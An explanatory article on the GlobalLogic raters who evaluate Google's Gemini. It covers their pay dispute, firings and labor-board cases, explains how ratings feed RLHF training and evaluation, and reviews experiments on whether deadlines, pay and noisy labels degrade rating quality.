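# What the GlobalLogic Gemini Rater Dispute Shows About Human Labor in AI Safety

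## The dispute at GlobalLogic and the work its raters did

In August 2025 more than 200 people who worked on Google's artificial intelligence products lost their jobs without warning. Most of them worked at GlobalLogic, a software and outsourcing company owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. They graded, corrected and rewrote answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. WIRED reported the layoffs in September, and other outlets retold the story, including HR Grapevine in *'Cut off'* (2025). The workers linked the layoffs to a dispute over pay and conditions that had run all year. GlobalLogic told one laid-off worker that the reason was a "ramp-down" and declined to comment to reporters.

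The industry uses the term "rater" for someone paid to judge, compare, correct or rewrite what an AI system produces. GlobalLogic has generalist raters and super raters. Super raters usually hold a master's degree or a doctorate and earn more, although the journalist Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, says both groups do the same kind of work.

Journalists, labor researchers and the workers' union concluded from the case that the quality and safety of leading AI models depend on workers with insecure jobs and too little time. To tell whether paying raters badly makes a model unsafe, you need to know what a rating is and how it is used.

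### From prompt to rating

The raters' jobs varied widely. Ricardo Levario, who had spent almost a decade in elementary schools before he joined GlobalLogic in 2023, graded and rewrote answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. Rachael Sawyer, a subcontractor whom Fraizer interviewed, helped teach Google's AI to screen out hate and violence, and some material in her project showed child sexual abuse. Another rater handled answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* repeats her remark to the Guardian that she pictured someone who had just been diagnosed sitting in a car and googling the text on her screen.

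Suppose that person asks which drugs doctors use. In a comparison task, a standard format in this work, the rater sees the question (the prompt) and two answers to it. Written guidelines explain what counts as a good answer and how to score it. The rater checks whether the claims in each answer are true (factuality) and whether the pages it cites support them (sourcing). An answer can pass one check and fail the other, for example by naming the right drug but citing a page that never mentions it, or by repeating a mistake from the page it cites. The rater then scores the answers and picks the better one, and may also have to write a justification or a corrected version.

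Projects of this kind often give the same task to a second rater. If the two disagree, they may meet and settle on one verdict, or a reviewer may decide. An agreed verdict makes the record clean but hides the disagreement, which was a sign that the question was hard or the guidelines were vague. GlobalLogic had an editor/reviewer role, but workers were turning it down because it paid too little, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*.

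The company also expects its content moderators to maintain 97 percent accuracy, Fraizer reports. Accuracy here presumably means agreement with a reviewer or an answer key, since no one can look up whether a borderline post is hateful. A rater can meet such a target by learning what the reviewer thinks. Raters also work under time limits, and many say they now get less time per task.

### What a developer does with a rating

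One use is training. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. It starts with preference labels: each label records which of two answers a rater judged better. Nobody could collect enough of these to supervise a chatbot's every answer, so the developer uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. A common formula links the scores to the raters' choices. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

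P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either one. If response A leads by one point, the chance that the rater chooses it is 73 percent, and with a two-point lead it is 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The chatbot then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, because training without one tends to produce answers that score well but read badly. Most of the answers are scored only by the reward model, without a human seeing them, and the reward model repeats the raters' consistent mistakes. Developers can use rewritten answers more directly, by training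 the chatbot to imitate them.

The other use is evaluation, which measures a model without changing it. A developer might run last month's and this month's versions on the same thousand prompts and ask raters which answers are better, or how many contain a false claim. The results go to the people who decide whether to release the new version. Careless ratings here give the developer a wrong idea of how good the model is, but they don't make the model itself worse. Google says publicly that it uses raters' feedback for evaluation and that the feedback does not directly affect its models.

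The same rating can be used to train a model or to evaluate it, and a rater at a vendor may be unable to tell which. So a rater who says "I trained Gemini" is often inferring that from what the task looked like.

### From 25 super raters to the August layoffs

Levario started on May 1, 2023, as one of GlobalLogic's first 25 super raters. By that summer the company was hiring up to 20 people a week, and when that wasn't enough, it brought in staffing agencies. Google pays GlobalLogic, which employs some raters directly and gets others through the agencies, and the agencies take a cut of those raters' wages. GlobalLogic is one of several vendors. Shannon Wait, an organizer with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimates that seven to ten contractors employ as many as 12,000 AI workers for Google. Google publishes no figure of its own. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, the vendors in the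 news were Appen and Accenture, and Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reported that their workers earned as little as $14 an hour.

Some GlobalLogic raters had begun to organize in private groups by late 2023. The open conflict began on January 21, 2025, when Levario and other union members used the company's internal social channels to send a survey on pay and working conditions to all 1,800 of their coworkers. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic barred the use of those channels during working hours.

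In a recording of a staff meeting, a manager explains the new rule. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, quotes her encouraging workers to "share memes" but saying that money and days off were not suitable topics to share with everyone. The day after the meeting, Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 am on the Monday, and by 1 pm Levario had lost his job. He says management told him he had violated the new policy.

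Union membership tripled, by Fraizer's account, and more firings followed. When Michael Bailey, a super rater, heard that his team's workload was going up, he said it would be nice to have his laid-off colleagues back to help. Managers called him to a disciplinary meeting for trying to "rally the troops". He recorded the meeting with consent and shared the audio in a private chat for union members. A team leader got into the chat and saw the recording, and GlobalLogic fired Bailey too. A third worker lost her job after she warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union. Federal labor law does exclude supervisors from bargaining units, and GlobalLogic was planning to have low-level leaders oversee performance reviews.

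In April the raters sent a demand letter to GlobalLogic's chief executive and to Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. They asked for fixed pay bands, paid leave for temporary and agency workers, and a path to permanent jobs. The Alphabet Workers Union letter also argues that "when employees suffer, products suffer", a claim that later coverage took up. It offers thin evidence for this, citing low morale, high turnover and the unfilled reviewer posts but no measurement of the ratings themselves.

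GlobalLogic also ordered staff back to the office, which fell hardest on disabled workers and people with caring duties. The year is uncertain. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* dates the order to July 2024, but it is usually dated to July 2025, a month before the layoffs. The year matters because an order from 2024 would predate the pay survey and could hardly be a response to it.

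Many of the raters who lost their jobs in August believed that their complaints about pay were the cause, according to Tom's Hardware, and some also feared that they had been training an automated replacement. The timing gives some support to the suspicion about pay. But hundreds of raters had already gone in the early months of 2025, and Fraizer's headcount drops from 1,800 in January to about 1,400 in May, more than a fifth. (The April letter still gives approximately 1,800, perhaps a figure left over from the survey.) This earlier decline fits GlobalLogic's "ramp-down" quite well. It does not rule out reprisal, since a company that has to cut jobs can still choose whom to cut. Finding out would require comparing how many union members and how many other raters lost their jobs, and GlobalLogic has not published those numbers.

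### What the raters earned

The published pay figures look contradictory at first.

| Raters | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist raters without a promotion | $16.00 to $19.57, average $17.47 | Alphabet Workers Union, April 2025 |
| Super raters in the same role | $20.00 to $30.00, average $21.85 | Alphabet Workers Union, April 2025 |
| Super raters, early full-time hires | $28 to $32 | WIRED, September 2025, through Outlook Business |
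| Super raters, later hires through agencies | $18 to $22 | WIRED, September 2025, through Outlook Business |
| Raters in general | $16 to $21 | The Guardian, September 2025, through Futurism |

Differences in when raters joined and who hired them explain most of the conflict between the pay figures. The Alphabet Workers Union letter says that some super raters who joined in 2023 started at $28 to $32, the same range WIRED gives for early direct hires. By 2025 the average super rater earned under $22, so most must have joined later, at lower pay. Fraizer reports that agency workers made around two-thirds of their coworkers' wages, which matches the ratio between the midpoints of WIRED's two ranges, $20 and $30. A small mismatch remains, since WIRED reports super rater pay as low as $18 and the union's survey found none below $20.

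The same survey found that 70 percent of respondents who had been promoted got no raise for it, and that 82.5 percent of all respondents had no paid time off. These numbers deserve some caution because the workers ran the survey themselves, the letter doesn't give the number of respondents, and people with grievances are more likely to respond. Still, the pay ranges agree with what reporters found separately, and GlobalLogic has not publicly disputed them.

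### The labor board cases and the question of who the employer is

The union took Levario's firing to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces workers' right to act together over their conditions. That right covers workers without a recognized union, including GlobalLogic's raters. The union filed the charge, case 32-CA-360463, on February 18, 2025, alleging retaliation and coercive rules. The NLRB's docket *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) shows an amended charge on May 30 and still listed the case as open in December 2025. The union filed a second charge on May 30 over an unnamed worker's discharge. That case, which has a separate NLRB docket with the same title (2025), was open as of April 2026. An individual in Florida filed a third charge against GlobalLogic on December 12, 2025. The NLRB's docket *Global Logic Inc* (2025) lists that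 case as open and does not indicate whether the person was a rater.

A charge is an accusation, which the agency investigates. If it finds merit, it prosecutes the employer before an agency judge, whose ruling can be appealed to the board's members and then to a federal court. The three dockets list only the charges, although the agency warns that its lists are incomplete. So no one has ruled that GlobalLogic broke the law. The survey, the new rule and the firings are not in serious doubt, though, and reporters have heard a recording of managers. Fraizer explains that an employer that lets staff chat about films and pets on the job must also let them talk about working conditions, a legal point on which much depends. If the recording is representative, GlobalLogic has a hard case to make, and it has not made one in public.

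Google says that the raters are Hitachi's employees, that Hitachi is responsible for their conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. US law can still treat a company in Google's position as a joint employer if it and the direct employer both have enough control over the same workers. Both companies then owe those workers an employer's duties, including the duty to bargain with their union. In its charge over Levario, the union calls GlobalLogic and Hitachi joint employers, but Google is not a party to the charge.

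The board has applied the doctrine to Google in another case. A group of writers and design analysts who produce content for Google through a subcontractor, Accenture Flex, voted 26 to 2 to join the Alphabet Workers Union in 2023, but Google refused to bargain with them. On April 8, 2026, in the NLRB's *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC, as joint employers* (2026), the board held that the refusal was illegal and ordered Google to bargain. Google had argued that since July 2024 it no longer set wage or benefit standards for Accenture Flex. The board declined to consider this argument because Google could have raised it before an earlier order in November 2024. The ruling therefore does not settle how much control Google has over those workers today, and it does not cover GlobalLogic's raters.

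Google told SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, that it would appeal, and it petitioned one federal appeals court. The union, which had not won the extra remedies it wanted, petitioned another. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Consolidation Order* (2026) sent both petitions to the Ninth Circuit by random draw. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Challenge to Joint Employer Ruling Heads to Ninth Cir* (2026) treats the draw as unfavorable to Google because that court has largely sided with the board. Law360's *Alphabet Workers Union* (2026), a running list of coverage of the case, showed no decision as of June 2026.

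Even a win for the union there might not help raters much. The board had earlier found that Google jointly employed YouTube Music workers at another contractor, Cognizant. Bloomberg Law's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* recounts that Google let that contract end in 2024. A court later threw out the ruling. Google could also end its contract with GlobalLogic, and raters at each of Google's other vendors would probably have to win bargaining rights on their own.

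## What raters and labor researchers say about deadlines, training and pay

The union says products suffer when employees suffer. Its argument is that raters who earn little and can easily lose their jobs can't refuse short deadlines. They then check less, so more bad answers get good ratings. Google relies on those ratings, and someone eventually reads a wrong answer about a drug. The evidence for the first half of this argument comes mostly from the raters themselves.

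### Timers and training

For a Guardian article in September 2025, the journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. Antonio Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reprinted it in full. He is a sociologist who studies the human work behind AI, and he comments in the article. One rater, who joined in early 2024, had 30 minutes for each task. About six months later she had 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each, sometimes more. She began to doubt the quality of her work. A fact-checker on another project has five minutes per task, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report on US data workers. (AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, and TechEquity is a nonprofit that campaigns on working conditions in tech.)

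As an illustration of these limits, a rater reading at 240 words a minute, an ordinary adult speed, needs a little over four minutes to read two 500-word answers. A 30-minute limit leaves her almost 26 minutes to check facts and write up a verdict, a 15-minute limit leaves about 11, and a five-minute limit leaves less than one. A minute is barely enough to open one cited page and look for the sentence that supports a claim, although raters do skim and the five-minute tasks may involve shorter texts.

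Vendors give each task an average estimated time, or AET, which is how long they expect it to take. The consequences of running over depend on the vendor. A worker at Telus, another of Google's vendors, described getting five minutes to check a YouTube video that could be three hours long, and no pay for any extra time. Other Telus workers reported earning $14 an hour. At that wage, a rater who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task effectively earns $7 an hour, so low pay can affect ratings even if morale is fine. A worker from one of GlobalLogic's staffing agencies recalled a manager telling a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

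Rebecca Jackson-Artis, the rater who worried about a stranger with bladder cancer, was an experienced writer with no medical expertise. She joined GlobalLogic in fall 2024 and had less than a week of training. Her managers first told her to put quality before speed, but within days they began asking why she was taking so long. After two months, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". By then she was also entering information herself, including the chemotherapy options.

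Two other accounts describe problems with the checks that should catch a hurried rater's mistakes. One worker told the Guardian that in meetings meant to settle disagreements, the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the answer. Casilli says, more mildly, that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group. The Guardian adds that working together can also make ratings more accurate, and nobody has counted how often these meetings end badly. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater and union member, said managers told raters who didn't know something to ask Gemini and move on, because independent research took too long. This could be worse, because if Gemini has a fact wrong, every rater who asks it may make the same mistake, and adding a second or third rater doesn't help.

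### Google's written instructions

The raters' recollections are easier to trust when documents support them. In December 2024, TechCrunch obtained guidance that Google had sent to GlobalLogic for the people rating Gemini. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that under the old rule, raters without "critical expertise" in a subject such as coding or math were to skip the task. The new rule was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a prompt if a large part of it was missing, or if it had harmful content that required a special consent form.

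One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better. A super rater on the West Coast later told the Guardian that he gets several questions a day he isn't qualified to handle, including recent ones on astrophysics and math. A shortage of experts may not explain this, since a rater with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted specialists in particular areas of biology, who then ended up doing the same tasks as everyone else. Academics also told The Christian Science Monitor that recruiters had misled them about the work.

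Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters would score only what they understood. That is a reasonable defense if Google uses the raters' notes, for example by ignoring factuality scores from raters who say they don't know the field. Google did not say whether it does. It also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, but this tests whether an answer is accurate with respect to the material the model was given, so it would not catch a chemotherapy answer that accurately repeats an outdated page.

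Earlier guidelines for Bard combined short deadlines with limited fact-checking. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported on documents that gave raters as little as three minutes to audit an answer. The guidelines asked raters to make sure that responses contained no inaccurate or misleading information, but to rely on what they knew or a quick web search. For judging helpfulness, the instructions were, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One sample answer about Michael Jackson dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guidelines called this error minor in context.

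So a rater who let the wrong date through was following instructions, and a rater with twice the pay and an hour for the task could have done the same. Google told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation. Three minutes might be enough for that, but that limit is harder to defend for another example in the same instructions, which concerned evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

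### The warning from Appen in 2023

Complaints about deadlines predate the dispute at GlobalLogic. Ed Stackhouse, who had rated for Google for ten years and worked for the vendor Appen, warned the US Senate in a letter dated May 15, 2023, that the speed of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. GlobalLogic's first super raters had started two weeks earlier. The letter appears in *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the published record of the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing the next day.

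That September, Stackhouse (2023) said in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten to verify. He said an automated system could lock slow raters out of their accounts, leaving them without pay for days or weeks. Raters could "release" a task that allowed too little time, but releasing too many could also get them locked out. Google disputed that an AI flagged raters for missing time targets, and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. The three-minute deadlines in Alba's documents support Stackhouse's account of the pace.

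Appen fired Stackhouse and five other raters on May 31, 2023, citing "business conditions". The Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) announced labor board charges two weeks later. Nine days after that, before any judge had ruled on the charges, Appen reinstated all six with back pay, as the union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023) reported.

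The warning soon had support in Congress. On September 13, Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey led a group of lawmakers who wrote to nine AI companies, including Google. *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023) gives October 11 as the deadline for replies. In the letter (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2023), the lawmakers argued, as Stackhouse had, that precarious conditions can "undermine the quality of the AI systems", since workers may have little time to assess an answer. Later that fall, a coalition of workers and civil society groups complained in a letter published by TechEquity (2023) that the companies had not answered adequately.

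### The 2025 survey

To find out how common such experiences are, the union and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their median pay was $15 an hour, which is below the GlobalLogic averages in the union's pay survey, as expected for a group with many Telus workers.

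Of the respondents, 69 percent, or about 110 people, had to meet AETs, and more than half of those people said the AETs were often too short to do the task accurately. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that more than 60 percent escalated or skipped tasks for this reason at least occasionally, and 33 percent did so every week. Short AETs therefore don't always lead to bad ratings, because a rater who skips a task for lack of time keeps a bad rating out of the data. So it matters a lot whether raters can skip tasks without punishment. Stackhouse said raters at Appen couldn't skip often, and Google's 2024 rule stopped Gemini raters from skipping for lack of expertise.

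The report's most striking number is that 87 percent of respondents are "regularly" assigned tasks for which they lack adequate training. The detailed answers are less dramatic:

| How often respondents get tasks they aren't trained for | Share |
|---|---|
| Multiple times per day | 20% |
| Multiple times per week | 26% |
| At least once per month | 37% |
| Never | 13% |

The top three rows add up to 83 percent. The headline figure seems to count everyone who didn't choose "never", including 4 percent whose answer the report doesn't give. Few people would call something that happens once a month regular, so the 46 percent who face it every week are a better measure. Only 15 percent called their training highly effective, while 36 percent called it not effective. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to meet the company's 97 percent accuracy target with almost no training, using documents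 that didn't cover many of the answers they saw.

The report's figures contain other errors. It says that 86 percent worry about paying their bills, but the two groups it combines, 63 and 26 percent, add up to 89. It also describes 31 percent as "nearly a quarter". These errors are small, but they are a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

### Ghost work and the labor scholars

The report's title echoes *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri. They use the term for paid human work hidden behind services that seem automatic. They argue that automation keeps creating such work, because when software takes over one task, companies need people for the next one that software can't yet do reliably. Raters are a good example, since there was little demand for people to grade a chatbot's essays before chatbots could write them. The fact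 that the work is hidden helps explain how poor conditions last, because customers who don't know that raters exist won't complain about how vendors treat them. But hidden work isn't necessarily bad work, and the raters' claim about quality needs its own evidence.

*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020), which Casilli wrote with Paola Tubaro and Marion Coville, describes people who prepare data for AI, people who check its output, and people who secretly do a job that customers believe a machine is doing. GlobalLogic's raters mostly check output. A developer needs checkers for as long as it keeps changing its product, so on this view their work is a permanent cost of running AI, and companies have a lasting reason to keep that cost low.

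Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who studies how companies produce data for AI, offers a different explanation for bad labels. She did fieldwork at two data annotation companies with Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020). They found that workers mostly applied categories that clients and managers had imposed on them, even arbitrary ones, whereas earlier researchers had often blamed the workers' personal biases. The *Moonwalker* example fits this finding well. If Miceli is right, higher pay and longer timers would help less than the union hopes unless raters could also challenge the guidelines.

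Adio Dinika, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), works with Miceli on the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. These workers can discover things an outsider wouldn't think to ask about, but they also have a stake in the findings. Dinika told the Guardian that raters are "invisible, essential and expendable", and that companies put safety first only until it slows them down. The layoffs and short contracts support his description of raters as expendable. His claim about safety concerns the companies' motives, which raters cannot easily observe.

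### What interviews and surveys can't measure

Raters' testimony is good evidence of what managers demanded, how long the timers ran and what it felt like to work under them. Raters at different vendors, in different years, give similar accounts of these points, and some of the documents match. But testimony can't establish an error rate, because how rushed or confident raters feel may not match how accurate they are. Measuring the effect of deadlines on errors would require giving the same tasks to raters with five minutes and raters with 15, then comparing their ratings with a reliable answer key. Neither the journalists nor the union did this.

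In the union's report, a rater at Cynet, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, recalled an answer saying that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder caused by some psychiatric drugs. The rater called this "completely false". Yet the American Academy of Neurology's 2013 treatment guideline lists ginkgo extract as probably effective, though on thin evidence. The model may have overstated the case, but the rater's verdict was further off. The story is fairly good evidence that raters need medical training, but we can't infer much from it about how often the model was wrong.

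The survey also can't show how common these complaints are among all raters. The organizers tried it out on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks. A random sample of 160 would usually put a percentage within about eight points of the true figure, but that margin doesn't apply to volunteers. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, although the survey may have missed those who had burned out and left or were too afraid to respond. The 15 interviewees came from respondents who volunteered for a longer conversation, and they are too few to represent 28 vendors.

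The organizers also had an interest in the outcome, because their report calls for collective bargaining, which is the union's work. The Alphabet Workers Union says it supported and amplified Stackhouse's letter. TechEquity's *To Sen. Schumer* lists the union and DAIR, where Dinika works, as fellow signatories of the coalition's 2023 letter to Congress. Agreement among the letter, the survey and the scholars is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be from people who had never worked together. This doesn't make the raters' accounts false, and Google and its vendors have at least as strong an interest in playing them down.

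A better sample would start from the vendors' staff lists, but outsiders don't have them, and confidentiality agreements make it hard to do without them. The union said in 2023 that such agreements discouraged thousands of contract workers from speaking out, and that the six Appen raters received an unsigned one minutes before they lost their jobs. One worker in the 2025 survey can't describe the job properly on a resume. A researcher checking ratings for errors would need to see the prompts, answers and guidelines, and raters risk their jobs by sharing them. GlobalLogic times its raters and holds them to an accuracy target, so it could probably check, without anyone's permission, whether the faster ratings are worse.

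## What experiments show about hurried ratings and the models trained on them

Without GlobalLogic's own data, the best evidence on the effects of deadlines and pay comes from experiments with other people doing other tasks. The union's argument holds only if bad conditions cause more rating errors and those errors make the trained model worse. Raters could make many more mistakes without much harm to the model if the mistakes cancel out over thousands of labels.

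### Longer time limits

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers two-choice questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. In a pilot with 55 workers, they tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Accuracy was only very slightly higher at 90 seconds than at 60 and, if anything, a little lower at 120 than at 90.

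Reading 5,000 words takes about 20 minutes at an ordinary speed, which means the pilot compared very rushed people with slightly less rushed people, so its result doesn't show that deadlines hardly matter. When GlobalLogic cut a task from 30 minutes to 15, it took away time a rater could have used to finish a real check.

Showing workers where to look helped more than giving them extra time. In the main experiment, with 194 workers and a 90-second limit, those who saw short excerpts supporting each answer got 72 to 74 percent of questions right, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Workers who had only the story got 62 to 70 percent. A rater checking Gemini's sources might benefit more from seeing the relevant sentence highlighted in the cited page than from having another 30 seconds.

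Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task closer to a rater's fact check. They showed 2,784 crowd workers tables from company reports, along with greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether each figure was right. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. After adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions, the researchers found that slower workers were more accurate. Slower workers accepted fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones. Because the workers chose their own pace, and a slow worker may be careful or just confused, neither result shows what happens when a manager shortens the timer.

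The kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82 percent of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. This supports the raters' complaints about training more than their complaints about timers, because someone who doesn't know the rules can still miss the error when given more time.

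Beck and colleagues also required some workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. Those workers let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. Raters who have to justify or rewrite an answer they mark down are similarly tempted to accept it, and a timer presumably makes the temptation stronger.

Speed may also matter less than fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. Agreement among the students held steady through the biggest speed-up and dropped most sharply later, after their pace had leveled off. By then two of them were giving the same label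 many times in a row, which suggests they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Three students are too few to generalize from, and the study's measure of agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since people who all skim can agree on a wrong label.

None of these tasks closely resembles reading two 500-word answers and checking their sources. Together they suggest that more time helps when raters know how to check an answer and have enough time to do it. Thirty extra seconds isn't enough to judge a long story, and an extra hour isn't enough for a rater who never studied physics to check an astrophysics answer.

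### Higher pay

The strongest evidence on pay comes from an older study, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015). The researchers offered 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 50 cents to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. The article had 500 to 700 words, about as long as one of the Gemini responses at GlobalLogic. They promised a randomly chosen group an extra dollar regardless of how many typos they found, and this group found 1.3 more on average than workers offered no bonus. Another group, who could earn the dollar only by finding 75 percent of the typos that others found, improved by the same amount and cost less.

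Workers paid three times as much caught another 6 or 7 percent of the typos. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, workers judged whether pairs of pictures were identical, and those who earned $1.50 again did better than those who earned 50 cents. But bonuses for good work made no clear difference when workers transcribed handwriting or heavily accented speech. The researchers argue that money improves results only on tasks where extra effort does. Each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more typos found, but workers who spent longer on the audio clips were no more accurate.

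Rating Gemini probably includes both kinds of task. Checking whether a page supports a claim is like proofreading, because a rater who keeps looking will usually find the answer. Judging an unfamiliar medical claim may be more like making out a word in a strong accent, where extra effort may not help. Even when more effort would help, a better-paid rater can't put in more once the timer has run out.

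Several earlier studies found that higher pay did not improve the quality of work. Mason and Watts, for example, found that it led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. Ho and colleagues suspect that the tasks in these studies were too easy, or that detailed instructions had already told workers what standard to meet. Their explanation fits the pattern, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Beck and colleagues also found no effect when they offered a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of their workers, perhaps because few people expected to win it.

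One result from the proofreading experiment is awkward for the union. Among workers offered no bonus, those guaranteed payment for finding at least one typo found 1.5 fewer typos than those without the guarantee. Apparently the fear of going unpaid had made people more careful. Insecurity can therefore improve work, depending on what workers fear. The Mechanical Turk workers risked losing their pay for sloppiness, but the GlobalLogic agency worker whose manager said "get your times down" risked losing a job for slowness, which is a reason to be less careful.

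These were also single tasks lasting a few minutes. They can't show whether better pay would keep experienced raters from leaving, which may matter more in a job that takes months to learn.

### Consistency in judgments of harm

Unlike raters who check for typos, raters who judge content safety, meaning whether an answer contains harmful material, often have no answer key. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, examines a dataset called PluriHarms. In it, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, from 0 to 100. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and nearly the same request in different words 0.

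The researchers counted raters as inconsistent if their scores for prompts on the same theme varied a lot relative to their scores overall. They report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher. If that pattern holds elsewhere, inconsistent raters make a dataset more permissive as well as adding random error.

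The 18.6 percent figure may be too high. An appendix describes a simulation with panels of five raters. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 verdicts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be about 11 percent. The published figure may combine both counts, which together come to almost 19 percent.

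The consistency measure also has a weakness, because two prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A rater who correctly gives one a 20 and the other a 90 will look inconsistent. So we can't assume that the "consistent" raters' scores are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the other raters would produce a better reward model.

The study also didn't vary participants' pay or deadlines. The researchers report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographics and personality did little to predict them. The study does show that the verdict on a borderline prompt can depend on which five people judge it. Vendors could reduce that problem by hiring more raters per prompt, but only if the raters' errors are independent.

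### Majority votes

Suppose three raters independently check an answer for a false claim, and each has probability p of being right. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so

P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three raters vote and each is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time. If haste lowers each rater's accuracy to 75 percent, the majority is right only 84.4 percent of the time. Each rater then makes two and a half times as many errors, while the majority's error rate rises more than fivefold, from 2.8 percent to 15.6 percent. Adding raters can make up for the lost accuracy. As long as each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a large enough panel will almost always reach the right verdict.

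Now suppose that the false claim can only be found by opening a cited page, and that the deadline leaves nobody time to open it. All three raters miss the claim, and so would a hundred more with the same deadline. If 15 percent of tasks are like this, the majority can't be right more than 85 percent of the time, however many people vote. Measuring agreement between raters won't reveal the problem, because they agree perfectly on those tasks.

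### Training on random errors

Random errors in preference labels seem to do modest harm. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 20,000 pairs of answers from each of two public datasets and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen pairs. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on this data using direct preference optimization, a common alternative to RLHF that trains the chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. The win rate is how often GPT-4o-mini judged the trained model's answers more helpful than reference answers.

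| Labels flipped | Win rate, Anthropic dialogues | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, UltraFeedback, error-tolerant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 58.3% | 63.5% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

Flipping 40 percent of the labels lowered scores by about five points on each dataset. The last column shows results for a training formula the team designed to tolerate wrong labels. On UltraFeedback, a model trained with that formula on 40 percent flipped labels did slightly better than one trained with the standard method on unflipped labels.

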